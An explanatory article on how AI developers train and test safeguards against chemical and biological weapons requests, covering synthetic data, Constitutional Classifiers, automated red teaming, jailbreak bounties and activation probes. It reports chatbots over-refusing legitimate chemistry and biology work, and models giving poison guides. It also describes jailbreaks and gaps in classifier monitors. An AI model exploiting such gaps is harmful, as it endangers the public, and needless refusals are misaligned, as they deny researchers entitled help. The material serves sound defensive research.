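# Synthetic attacks, red teaming and jailbreak bounties as substitutes for real incidents

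## Why there are so few real attacks to learn from

Companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, try to stop those systems from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. To build and test these protections, they need examples of people asking for such help, but they have very few real ones. So they create examples by having models write harmful requests, paying outsiders to break through the protections, and bringing in specialists to attack the finished product.

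A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down certain requests. Account bans are cruder and take effect after the misuse. Classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations and block harmful ones, depend on examples more than any other safeguard. Developers train a classifier on conversations already labeled harmful or harmless, and they need a separate labeled set to measure its mistakes.

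Some of those mistakes are false positives, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request. These are a serious problem in biology, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask about the same pathogen. Digital Trends reported that Claude's restrictions got in the way of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. It also relayed that OpenAI's executives were reluctant to make models refuse large numbers of biology questions. A developer therefore can't just block every mention of a disease, and needs examples good enough to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

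Everyday abuse produces plenty of real examples. A spammer sends the same message to a million people, some of them mark it as junk, and the filter's developers have new labels the same day. If the filter misses a few messages, little harm follows. Requests for help with weapons produce far fewer examples. The person may ask only once and has every reason to disguise the purpose, and there is no recipient to report the message. Developers may not learn whether the request was serious until a court case months later, if ever. An actual attack would settle the question, but developers can't wait for a catastrophe to collect training data.

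### Universal jailbreaks and the untrained attacker

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to give help its safeguards should block. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most or all dangerous questions in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, explains why.

The argument starts from uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from using a model. It concerns a non-expert whom a model might raise to something like expert performance. This person can't check scientific claims, so the model's answers have to be reliably right. The work has many steps, so the model has to help with the great majority of the questions that come up. Its instructions also have to be specific and complete, because someone without training can't work from general knowledge. A jailbreak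 that works on one question in ten wouldn't get this person through the work, but a universal jailbreak would in effect give them an unguarded model.

The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the attacker is untrained and the task is long. A microbiologist who is stuck at one step needs only one answer. Somebody who wants to poison a spouse may also need only one, and an ordinary jailbreak or a single lapse in the model's refusals would be enough to get it. This affects how the real cases should be read, because many of them concern poisons.

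### The record of organic incidents

An organic incident is a real attempt at misuse by a real user, rather than one staged or written for a test. Developers describe some of these in periodic threat reports. *This is the kind of request that gets you banned by OpenAI* (Gülen, 2025) covered OpenAI's October 2025 report, in which the company described banning accounts linked to suspected Chinese government entities after users asked for proposals to monitor social media. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covered the February 2026 report, which described romance scammers, people posing as law firms and US officials, and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that produced short comments and images blaming data centers for Americans' electricity costs.

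The operators in the June case had uploaded to ChatGPT a document setting out their objectives and strategies, which is very strong evidence of intent. Propaganda also has to appear in public to work, so an investigator can look for it outside the chatbot. The operators' ability is hardly in doubt, since posting comments takes little skill. But nobody can tell from a threat report how often such operations occur, because the company chooses which cases to publish.

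The Wall Street Journal published the fullest public account of weapons requests in July 2026, reporting that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. Its sources were current and former employees of AI companies, along with policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. OpenAI said most of the requests concerned poisons, according to Pearl (2026) in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, and biology and terrorism experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of them "deadly accurate". Some users received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* cited the same investigation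 as finding that Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok had received similar requests.

Apart from some staged tests by the technology company Cisco, these findings appear to concern people using chatbots for their own purposes. They are good evidence that the safeguards of the time failed in some real conversations, but much weaker evidence about the people asking. The experts graded the answers, and someone who asks about poison may be a novelist, a student, a frightened relative or a murderer.

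OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the authorities, and US law did not require it to. The company says it reports conversations when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm, so it presumably judged, perhaps correctly, that these did not meet that standard. But without further investigation, none of these accounts can become a confirmed case, so anyone training a classifier has to treat these hundreds of conversations as suspected cases.

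Even the count is uncertain. Pearl dated the hundreds of users to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder reported that they had accumulated since that summer. Pearl also noted that the Journal did not fully explain how the requests were discovered, which matters because any count of detected requests depends on the detector.

A chatbot's accurate answer provides uplift only if it lets a person do more than they could have managed otherwise. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its own risk framework, but said it had no conclusive proof that the model could put serious biological harm within a beginner's reach, according to Digital Trends. The Decoder called it an open question whether chatbots create new risks or merely make available information easier to find. In an example Pearl gave from outside the CBRN field,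 members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl said a reputable book would probably have helped them as well. Even a completed attack in which the attackers consulted a chatbot may therefore not prove uplift.

Court cases might provide firmer labels, because courts can compel evidence that a company's reviewers never see. In the case closest to the developers' fears, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a Hyderabad doctor and two younger men in November 2025 over an alleged plot, directed by a handler from the Islamic State's Central Asian branch, to poison large numbers of people with the plant toxin ricin. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) draws on an assessment by Indago Technologies that the doctor had used ordinary search engines and at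 least one public chatbot to research chemicals and possible suppliers. According to The Indian Express' *From invisible life to national probe*, officials treated his AI searches, together with the seized materials, as a sign that he was trying to make the toxin. His lawyer, however, says a stranger lured him into making castor oil and never instructed him to extract ricin.

India's National Investigation Agency charged all three in May 2026, alleging that the doctor had turned his home into a clandestine laboratory, as Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* reported. If the allegations hold up, the intent is clear, but it is uncertain whether he could have carried out an attack. Investigators believed that he had neither isolated the toxin nor found an effective way to deliver it, and the chatbot was one of several research tools. The case would also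 make an awkward training example, because questions about where to buy a chemical are almost always harmless. A classifier that learned to block them would mostly block people with legitimate reasons to ask, such as chemists.

In October 2025, North Carolina police arrested a woman on a charge of attempting to murder her husband. An officer's affidavit, reported in The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs*, alleged that she had used ChatGPT to research lethal and incapacitating drug combinations and the effects of several plant poisons. Prosecutors dropped the case the following April, citing insufficient evidence. The husband has since sued OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*, his complaint says she framed her questions as self-protection, telling the chatbot that he might try to poison her.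 Such a conversation could be read as a plan with a cover story or as the fear of someone in a collapsing marriage. The criminal case ended without a verdict even though police and prosecutors had far more to go on than any classifier does.

Intent is clearest in cases where someone has set off a bomb. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reported that, according to the authorities, the main suspect in the bombing of a California fertility clinic had researched explosives with an AI chat program. It also reported that a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. These incidents show that people preparing violence consult chatbots, but they fall outside the CBRN category, and the chat records alone can't establish that the answers made either attack possible.

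Serious plots with toxins were rare long before chatbots existed. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 ricin-related plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, roughly one a year, none of which caused mass casualties. The United Nations team that monitors sanctions on al-Qaida and the Islamic State reports that both groups have shown sustained interest in chemical and biological weapons but have so far struggled with the technical challenges, according to The Tribune's *India's ricin plot bust exposes ISIS push towards bioterrorism*. Only some plotters will use any given company's chatbot, so a developer could plausibly go years without a court-confirmed case.

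### Why heavy traffic does not fill the gap

Real attempts are hard to collect, even from a popular chatbot's many conversations, because their base rate, meaning their share of all exchanges, is low. This remains a problem even if the developer runs a classifier over the traffic and has people check whatever it flags.

Take a purely hypothetical service with 100 million exchanges, of which 10 are real attempts to get help with a weapon. Suppose the classifier flags 0.05% of traffic, a rate that Anthropic has reported for one of its newer classifiers. Then:

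- 100,000,000 × 0.0005 = 50,000 flags
- 10 ÷ 50,000 = 1 real attempt in every 5,000 flags

This assumes the classifier catches all ten. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, checking them all takes more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. The reviewer also has to recognize the ten from transcripts that may be as ambiguous as the one in North Carolina.

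A more selective classifier helps, but not enough. If it flagged a tenth as much traffic and still caught every real attempt, one flag in 500 would be real. For half of the flags to be real, it could flag only 20 of the 100 million exchanges. The share of real flags would also rise if attacks were more common. With 1,000 real attempts instead of 10, all of them caught at the original flag rate, one flag in 50 would be real.

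The missed attempts are a worse problem, because nobody reads the traffic that the classifier lets through. If it had caught only five of the ten attempts, reviewers would still have 50,000 flags to check, and the other five attempts would be unread among 99.95 million exchanges. Ten confirmed cases are also too few to test the classifier well. A classifier that catches 74% of attempts in the long run still has about a 5% chance of catching ten out of ten (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on ten cases doesn't rule out a classifier that misses about a quarter of attempts.

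Developers use three substitutes for real attacks. Synthetic data are examples that a model writes on instruction, in whatever quantity the developer wants. A jailbreak bounty pays outsiders for each qualifying jailbreak they report. In expert red teaming, specialists attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. Training a safeguard takes a great many labeled examples, and most of these are synthetic. Testing one takes opponents who will try what its makers did not think of, so developers use bounties and red teams for that, though they often train on the resulting jailbreaks too.

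## How developers write synthetic attacks and train a classifier on them

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues described step by step how Anthropic makes synthetic training examples. The process starts with a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. One language model uses the list to generate many invented conversations, and a second model, the classifier, learns from them to recognize forbidden content.

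The team had first tried the simpler approach of training the chatbot's own model to resist attacks that had worked. In preliminary experiments, this training didn't carry over reliably to new settings, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. A separate classifier also has the advantage that developers can retrain it without changing the model it guards.

Sharma and colleagues built two versions of the system. Their best-known results come from different versions, so it helps to keep them apart.

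| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden topics | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons only |
| Model trained as the classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is cheaper to run |
| Training data from automated red teaming | Yes | No |
| Effect on real traffic | About 44% of conversations refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals than without classifiers |
| Main test | People competing for a bounty | Attacks assembled by software |

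### Writing the constitution

Anthropic calls the list of permitted and forbidden content a constitution. In the later system, the constitution forbids content on acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the substances most tightly controlled under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also forbids content on getting around the controls on their sale.

The permitted side is much longer. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as that of cooking, medicines and batteries, and unrelated subjects, such as writing a movie review. It also includes crimes that don't involve chemical weapons, such as counterfeiting money, running a Ponzi scheme and building a bomb. The classifier is only meant to detect content about chemical weapons, so bomb-making counts as harmless for its purposes, and Claude's own refusal training has to handle those requests.

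The constitution's permitted list includes purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production, ordering a product on Amazon and getting access to a college laboratory. Purifying, scaling up, ordering and laboratory access also appear on the forbidden list, so these harmless examples are presumably there to stop the classifier from reacting to the words alone. The constitution also permits very basic or vague information about chemical weapons, so a student can still ask what sarin is.

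Examples generated from the permitted list help a classifier catch attacks as well as spare harmless users. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without these examples, including them improved robustness by over 40%, even though both versions also trained on a fixed pool of harmless text. The harmless examples help because a developer can tolerate only so many false positives. If a classifier can't reliably recognize everyday chemistry as harmless, it gives it high scores. The developer then has to raise the score at which the classifier blocks, which lets more attacks through.

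### From a category to a labeled example

The constitution lists both permitted categories, such as "explaining the properties of household chemicals", and forbidden ones, such as "acquiring restricted chemicals".

Both go first to a helpful-only model, which Anthropic has trained to be helpful but not to refuse, because an ordinary version of Claude would decline to write half of the material. This model writes questions that a user might ask in each category. For household chemicals it might write a question about why vinegar removes limescale, and for restricted chemicals it writes requests for help in obtaining them. It then writes answers, including some that give the forbidden help.

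Each synthetic example takes its label from its category, so nobody has to infer the imaginary user's intent, which police and prosecutors could not always establish in the real cases. But the label is right only if the model followed its instructions. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, and a refusal filed under "acquiring restricted chemicals" would be labelled harmful while containing nothing harmful. A classifier trained on enough of these could start blocking refusals, so another language model removes them. Sharma and colleagues found that filtering out off-topic answers was also crucial.

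The surviving examples are fairly similar because one model wrote them all. The team makes varied copies by translating them into other languages, paraphrasing them, changing the background instructions that come before a conversation, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also combines these changes. Each copy keeps its original label because its meaning stays the same. Harmless examples, such as the vinegar question, need the same variety as forbidden ones. If only forbidden examples appeared in French, the classifier could learn to treat French as suspicious.

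Finally, the team adds harmless text that did not come from the constitution. Contractors supplied it, and Anthropic did not use its customers' conversations for this purpose. This text gives the classifier some ordinary requests from outside the list of categories, since no list could cover everything people ask a chatbot.

The constitution makes the process easy to repeat. If the classifier blocks too many questions about a harmless topic such as fertilizers, developers can add that topic to the permitted list, generate new examples and train again. Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives this way in preliminary experiments. Developers can also add a newly recognized danger to the forbidden list without waiting for anyone to ask about it.

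### Attacks written by another model

Developers can write attacks fairly mechanically by rewriting questions in the style of a known jailbreak. Automated red teaming is more ambitious because a model composes the attack itself. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to write test questions for a chatbot and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies.

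In Anthropic's version, a helpful-only model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and a forbidden question from the synthetic data. It outlines a whole conversation and then fills in the outline stage by stage, which allows long attacks spread over several messages. Other models judge whether the target gave a harmful answer. Successful attacks go into a pool, and the attacking model can draw examples from it for its next attempts.

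In many of these successes, the target had said something harmful but hadn't answered the original question, and classifiers trained on such attacks performed worse. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept an attack only if the answer overlapped enough with what a helpful-only model would say when asked the question directly. They also had to balance the attacks with a nearly equal number of harmless conversations about the same dangerous subjects, such as one about whether international law bans chemical weapons.

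The attacks from automated red teaming and their harmless counterparts generally made up less than 2% of the training examples. The team found that these examples improved the prototype, but left them out of the later system because, in preliminary experiments, the harmless conversations were so close to the forbidden categories that they blurred the distinction the classifier was supposed to learn. The later system's training attacks came from the constitution and the mechanical rewriting, so automated red teaming did not contribute to its results.

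### Screening the question and the answer

The examples train two classifiers. The input classifier reads what the user has written, and the output classifier reads Claude's answer as it appears.

Both classifiers start out as language models. The input classifier receives the user's whole message inside a template that describes the task, and it completes a sentence stating whether the message is harmful. This uses a language model's existing skill at predicting the next word. The team also trains the input classifier to block attempts to set up a coded way of communicating, since the output classifier might not be able to decode the answer.

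The output classifier's task is harder because it must judge an answer before the answer is complete. Chatbots display their answers as they write them, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a check at the end would come after the user had read everything. After every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

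To train it, Sharma and colleagues minimize a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's predictions get worse. In slightly simplified notation, the loss for an answer of T tokens is:

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, 2, …, T

Here the label y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and p_k is the classifier's estimate, after k tokens, of the probability that the full answer is harmful.

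L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, measures how far the estimate is from the label. For a harmful answer it equals −ln(p_k), so an estimate of 0.9 gives about 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 gives about 2.30. For a harmless answer it equals −ln(1 − p_k), which swaps these two values. The total loss adds up L_BCE at every token, so it is lower the earlier the classifier recognizes whether an answer will be harmful.

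L_NTP is the usual loss for next-token prediction, the task language models are first trained on. It measures how badly the classifier predicts the text itself. It is kept in the sum so that the model doesn't lose its general grasp of language while it specializes, and λ controls how strongly it counts.

It is better to define p_k as the classifier's highest score up to token k than as its score at token k, because a single high score stops the answer and the system can't take that decision back. Suppose the scores on a harmless answer are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, and the system stops when a score reaches 0.7. The user never sees the third token, yet its own score gives it a loss of only −ln(0.8), or about 0.22. Using the highest score so far, 0.8, gives it a loss of −ln(0.2), or about 1.61, which reflects the damage much better.

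Training on the highest score alone can be unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the one token where the score peaked. Sharma and colleagues blend the two:

p_k = (1 − ω) × (score at token k) + ω × (highest score so far)

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, so the classifier learns from every token at first and gradually shifts to learning the task it will perform.

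Stopping an answer is of little use if the dangerous part has already appeared, so the team tested whether the output classifier intervened early enough. They took about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and, where the classifier had caught one, kept only the text that would have appeared before it intervened. A grading model then compared what was left with an unguarded model's answer, and rated the visible text as already harmful in 117 cases, or about 1.2% of all the attempts.

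### Setting the threshold

Developers must choose how high a trained classifier's score has to be before the system blocks a message. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate questions from chemists.

A developer can measure a classifier's false positives much more easily than the attacks it misses, because false positives can be counted on real traffic. The rarity of weapons requests makes real attacks hard to collect, but it also means that almost every refusal in a random sample must be a mistake. At a hypothetical rate of 10 real attempts in 100 million exchanges, a sample of 5,000 would contain 0.0005 of a real attempt on average, so the developer can treat all the classifier's blocks as false positives without reading the conversations.

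A sample of real traffic doesn't help developers estimate how many attacks a classifier misses, because it contains practically no attacks. Even a classifier that never blocked anything would look perfect on it. Developers can estimate the miss rate only by supplying attacks.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most attacks in their own jailbreak dataset while keeping false positives below fixed limits. On WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, the limits were an increase of 0.5 percentage points for longer conversations and a total rate of 5% for single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of questions designed to reveal excessive refusal, the limit was an increase of 5 percentage points.

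Setting the threshold therefore means weighing data drawn largely from real people's requests against data drawn largely from attacks that Anthropic's researchers thought someone might try. If real attackers behave differently, the threshold may be too high or too low, and the traffic data won't show it.

### What the protection costs

The team designed the prototype to be as robust as possible, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a commercial product. Participants in the human bounty program attacked this prototype, so its high refusal rate matters when interpreting how well it held up.

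For the later system, the team greatly expanded the permitted list, used more training data and more kinds of rewriting, and reset the thresholds. Refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. In a summary on Anthropic's website, Sharma and colleagues noted that the rise was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to establish the size of the increase, but the result doesn't show that there was none. If the figure is right, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse about 3,800 more of them.

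The narrower subject also helped reduce false positives. When the team applied its improved methods to the prototype's wider constitution, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

These mistakes affect some users more than others. Among chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that Claude had already refused. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test written by specialists. A professional chemist asking advanced questions would therefore be wrongly blocked far more often than the average user. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem seems to be that smaller classifiers are worse at chemistry.

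Running the classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of computation. The estimate uses Anthropic's prices for each model and a sample of 1,000 real exchanges, in which users' inputs averaged about 19,000 tokens and Claude's answers about 600. Most of the text the classifiers process is therefore input, which includes long documents and earlier messages.

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues presented these costs as acceptable for a working product. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's paper on a redesigned system, that the same costs had made the earlier system less viable.

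Instead of training a classifier on synthetic data, a developer could instruct a capable model to look out for chemical weapons. The team tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three variants: instructions alone, instructions with step-by-step reasoning, and instructions with 32 examples from the training data. Although the trained classifiers started from a smaller model, they blocked more attacks and added fewer refusals than any of the three. They also cost less to run. This is good evidence that the synthetic examples taught the classifiers something that a description of the task did not.

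### The automated test

To measure missed attacks, the team built a large set of jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. Software generated the attempts by combining published jailbreaks, attacks that Anthropic's own testers had found against earlier prototypes, and text transformations such as translation and rewording.

An attack can disguise a harmful question so thoroughly that even a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards, doesn't give a harmful answer. Blocking such an attack doesn't show that a classifier prevents harm, so the team discarded any attack that failed against a helpful-only model.

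The grading rubric was a list of topics drawn from an unguarded model's answers to the plain question. An attack succeeded if the answer covered at least two topics and at least a quarter as many as a typical unguarded answer. If unguarded answers covered 12 topics on average, an attack needed 3. Another model then had to confirm that the answer addressed the question. A quarter is a low threshold, half the one used in the bounty program, so the test probably counts some answers of little use as successes.

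The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. With the classifiers in place, none of the transformations got answers to all ten questions, which suggests that they also offered some protection against universal jailbreaks.

The fall from 86% to 4.4% is too large to be explained by reasonable disagreements about grading. But neither percentage measures how often attackers succeed in general. The team had chosen attacks that worked on an unguarded model, so the 86% doesn't mean that someone who tries to trick Claude usually succeeds. The 4.4% is an average over a particular list of attacks and would be higher or lower with a different mix. An attacker who finds a method that works will also keep using it rather than pick at random from the list.

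The same kind of test is more reliable for comparing classifiers, because they all face the same attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that larger ones were consistently more robust. Training on more synthetic data also improved robustness substantially, and using more kinds of rewriting generally helped. Developers can therefore make classifiers more robust with more computing power and synthetic examples, without waiting for more real attacks. These comparisons don't measure how far the gains carry over to different conversations.

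### Synthetic attacks as judges of a synthetic defense

Anthropic used models to write attacks and trained a classifier on them. It then reported that the classifier was good at stopping a set of test attacks, which it had assembled in much the same way as the training attacks. This makes the evaluation circular, and good results were to be expected.

The team built a held-out set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts to test whether the classifiers had merely memorized the styles in their training examples. It used only attack methods and transformations that it had kept out of the training data. Some of the jailbreaks were entirely new, and some were designed specifically to get past classifiers. Classifiers that had only memorized styles should have failed badly on this set.

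It is somewhat unclear how the headline figures relate to this set. The paper reports the fall from 86% to under 5% on held-out attempts, while Anthropic's summary reports it on 10,000 synthetic prompts, many more than the held-out set contains. The scaling experiments test familiar and held-out attacks separately. In those experiments, the input classifier was somewhat less accurate on held-out attacks, and the gap was smaller for larger models. So the classifiers learned more than a list of tricks, but not everything they learned carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

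The output classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones, but the held-out attacks were a much weaker test of it than of the input classifier. The team had held them out only from the input classifier's training. An answer obtained by an unfamiliar trick may look much like any other harmful answer, so the output classifier's task was not necessarily new. Sharma and colleagues also suspected that the held-out attacks tended to make Claude's answers worse, and that garbled answers are easier to spot.

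The choice of thresholds is a further weakness, although probably a small one. The team picked the thresholds that worked best on its jailbreak dataset and then reported results on attacks of the same kind. That breaks a basic rule of testing, but tuning only two thresholds leaves little room to overfit to thousands of attacks.

The shared constitution creates a real blind spot, though one could argue in Anthropic's defense that it is less of a flaw in the arithmetic.

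Developers used the same list of forbidden topics to generate the training examples and to guide the model that wrote the grading rubrics. If the list omitted a dangerous step, the classifier would not learn to block it and the rubric might not count it. Holding out attack methods for testing does not solve this problem, because the held-out attacks still cover the same topics.

Model-written attacks can also be less varied than their number suggests. When Perez and colleagues rewarded their attacking model for provoking offensive replies, its success rate rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but most of its questions repeated one successful approach, and 78% contained the word "invisible". Anthropic's test drew on many published and internally discovered methods, which should make such repetition less likely. But people still chose the methods, and 10,000 combinations of familiar parts may contain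 far fewer distinct ideas.

The test's main limitation is that its attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a person whose request is blocked can think about why and try something else. The held-out set shows that the classifiers could handle some tricks that were not in their training data, but not how they would fare against someone looking for tricks they can't handle. People did get further than the test would suggest. One participant found a universal jailbreak during a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic reported 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in a system of the same two-classifier design.

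### How OpenAI describes its data

OpenAI also starts from a written classification of content. Its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks, describes a taxonomy of biological threats. The most important categories are weaponization, which has almost no legitimate use; high-risk dual-use biology, which is substantial practical help that could be used to develop a vaccine or a weapon; and low-risk dual-use biology, such as general scientific explanations.

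The taxonomy serves much the same purpose as Anthropic's constitution, but OpenAI used it both to train the chatbot's model and to build the system that monitors it. It trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weaponization and to withhold detailed, actionable instructions on dual-use subjects. In the monitoring system, a fast classifier flags anything related to biology and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which classifies the answer under the taxonomy and determines whether the user may see it.

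In this arrangement, the fast classifier only has to recognize biology, and real examples of people discussing biology are plentiful. The reasoning model makes the difficult judgment, and testing that judgment still requires examples of dangerous requests.

OpenAI has disclosed less about where its examples come from. According to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), people with master's degrees and doctorates in biology helped create and validate its evaluation data. The company also said it had used lessons from earlier deployments to improve its technical systems and was withholding details that might help someone get around its safeguards. The post doesn't give the share of the training data that a model wrote. Specialists can catch scientific errors that a model might make in its examples, but they can write far fewer examples than a model can, and they still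 have to imagine what an attacker would ask.

Real conversations play a larger part in OpenAI's general safety tests. In the 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported results on conversations chosen to represent difficult examples from production data, across its categories of disallowed content. Such a test is closer to what users do than anything a model invents from a list. It works best for abuse that users attempt often. It works less well for weapons requests because real examples are scarce, which is why developers started inventing attacks.

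## How well synthetic training data carries over to other conversations

Developers train classifiers on invented conversations and then rely on them to judge real ones. Researchers use the term distribution shift for any difference between a classifier's training examples and the ones it receives in use. Real users make typos, paste in long documents and ask about things that the training data doesn't cover.

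Anthropic's held-out attacks used unfamiliar tricks, but they still covered topics from the constitution used to generate the training data. Other researchers have tested larger shifts from the training data by running detectors on conversations that different people had collected for different purposes.

Most of these researchers study activation probes. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input instead of the text. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so running a probe adds almost no computation. Probes also train so quickly that one researcher can train thousands of them on different data. Training that many classifiers like Anthropic's, which are language models themselves, would take a great deal of computation.

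### Ranking conversations and catching them

Researchers often compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as an attack, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a detector gives two attacks scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless messages scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of an attack with a harmless message, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.

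In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, using examples generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, most of them written by people, including medical records and dialogues between doctors and patients. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, which is good evidence that synthetic training data can carry over to real text.

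A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most cases at a threshold a developer could use. When the team allowed false alarms on only 1% of low-stakes conversations, its best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model it tested as a monitor caught 55%. On the hypothetical service with 10 real attempts among 100 million exchanges, a detector with the probe's error rates would catch about four of the attempts and flag about a million harmless exchanges.

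GPT-4o also labeled the test conversations, so a probe could have scored well by matching its labels even where they were wrong. McKenzie and colleagues had people label some of the same conversations and found substantial agreement with GPT-4o's labels, which reduces this concern.

### How many examples a probe needs

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how probes for three concepts improve as the number of synthetic examples grows. High-stakes probes test for situations where a lot could go wrong, harmful-reply probes test for answers that could hurt a person, and instruction probes test whether an answer does what the user asked.

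Four language models generated the training conversations, working from either a general or a detailed prompt. The general prompt defined the concept and gave an example. The detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test, which is more than a developer usually knows about future attackers. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these examples, using the activations of four different models, and tested them on 14 evaluation sets. He then fitted a curve to the results:

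A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

A(n) is the AUROC after training on n examples. The curve starts at L and approaches U, and k controls how abruptly it rises. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples needed for half of the total improvement, since the denominator is 2 when n equals m.

On a hypothetical curve that rises from 0.5 toward 0.9, with k equal to 1, a probe with a half-gain size of 22 reaches about 0.81 with 80 examples. If the half-gain size is 164, the probe reaches only about 0.63 with 80 examples and needs about 590 to reach 0.81.

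Checkervarty found a median half-gain size of 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction-following. The choice of concept and evaluation set accounted for 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale). The model that wrote the examples, the model whose activations the probe read and the level of detail in the prompt together accounted for less than 10%.

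Checkervarty is a single independent researcher, and his comparison covers only three concepts, none of them about weapons. For a third of the curves that rose at all, the plausible values of the half-gain size span more than a factor of ten, so the medians are more trustworthy than any one curve. Small probes may also stop improving long before a larger classifier would. The results therefore don't show that a few hundred examples are enough for a weapons classifier, but the reason the concepts differed may well apply to one.

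### Why some concepts need more

Instruction-following could be harder to learn. It also had six evaluation sets, while the other concepts had four each, and more kinds of conversation might require more data. Checkervarty tested these explanations by treating each evaluation set as a separate kind of conversation. For each kind, he trained probes on examples of that kind alone, on examples of all kinds mixed together, and on the mixture without that kind.

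He also measured transfer by training a probe on one kind and testing it on the others. The table gives medians, which are for generated examples in every row but the last.

| | High-stakes situations | Harmful replies | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, training on the tested kind alone | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size, training on all kinds mixed | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the improvement kept without the tested kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
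| AUROC on other kinds, generated examples | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUROC on other kinds, real examples | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

A probe needed roughly the same small number of examples to learn any single kind of conversation, whatever the concept. Concepts differed much more in how far training on one kind helped with the others. A probe that had learned to spot high stakes in medical records could also spot them in requests to software tools, but an instruction-following probe that had learned to recognize needless refusals had learned little about answers that contradict a document. Checkervarty estimates that this weaker carryover explains 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction-following and the other two concepts on generated examples, and 66% on real ones.

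It would have been hard to predict which concepts behave this way, because the kinds of high-stakes conversation looked as different from one another as the kinds of instruction-following did. Checkervarty also tried 118 measurable properties of the evaluation sets, and none predicted the half-gain size better than knowing the concept.

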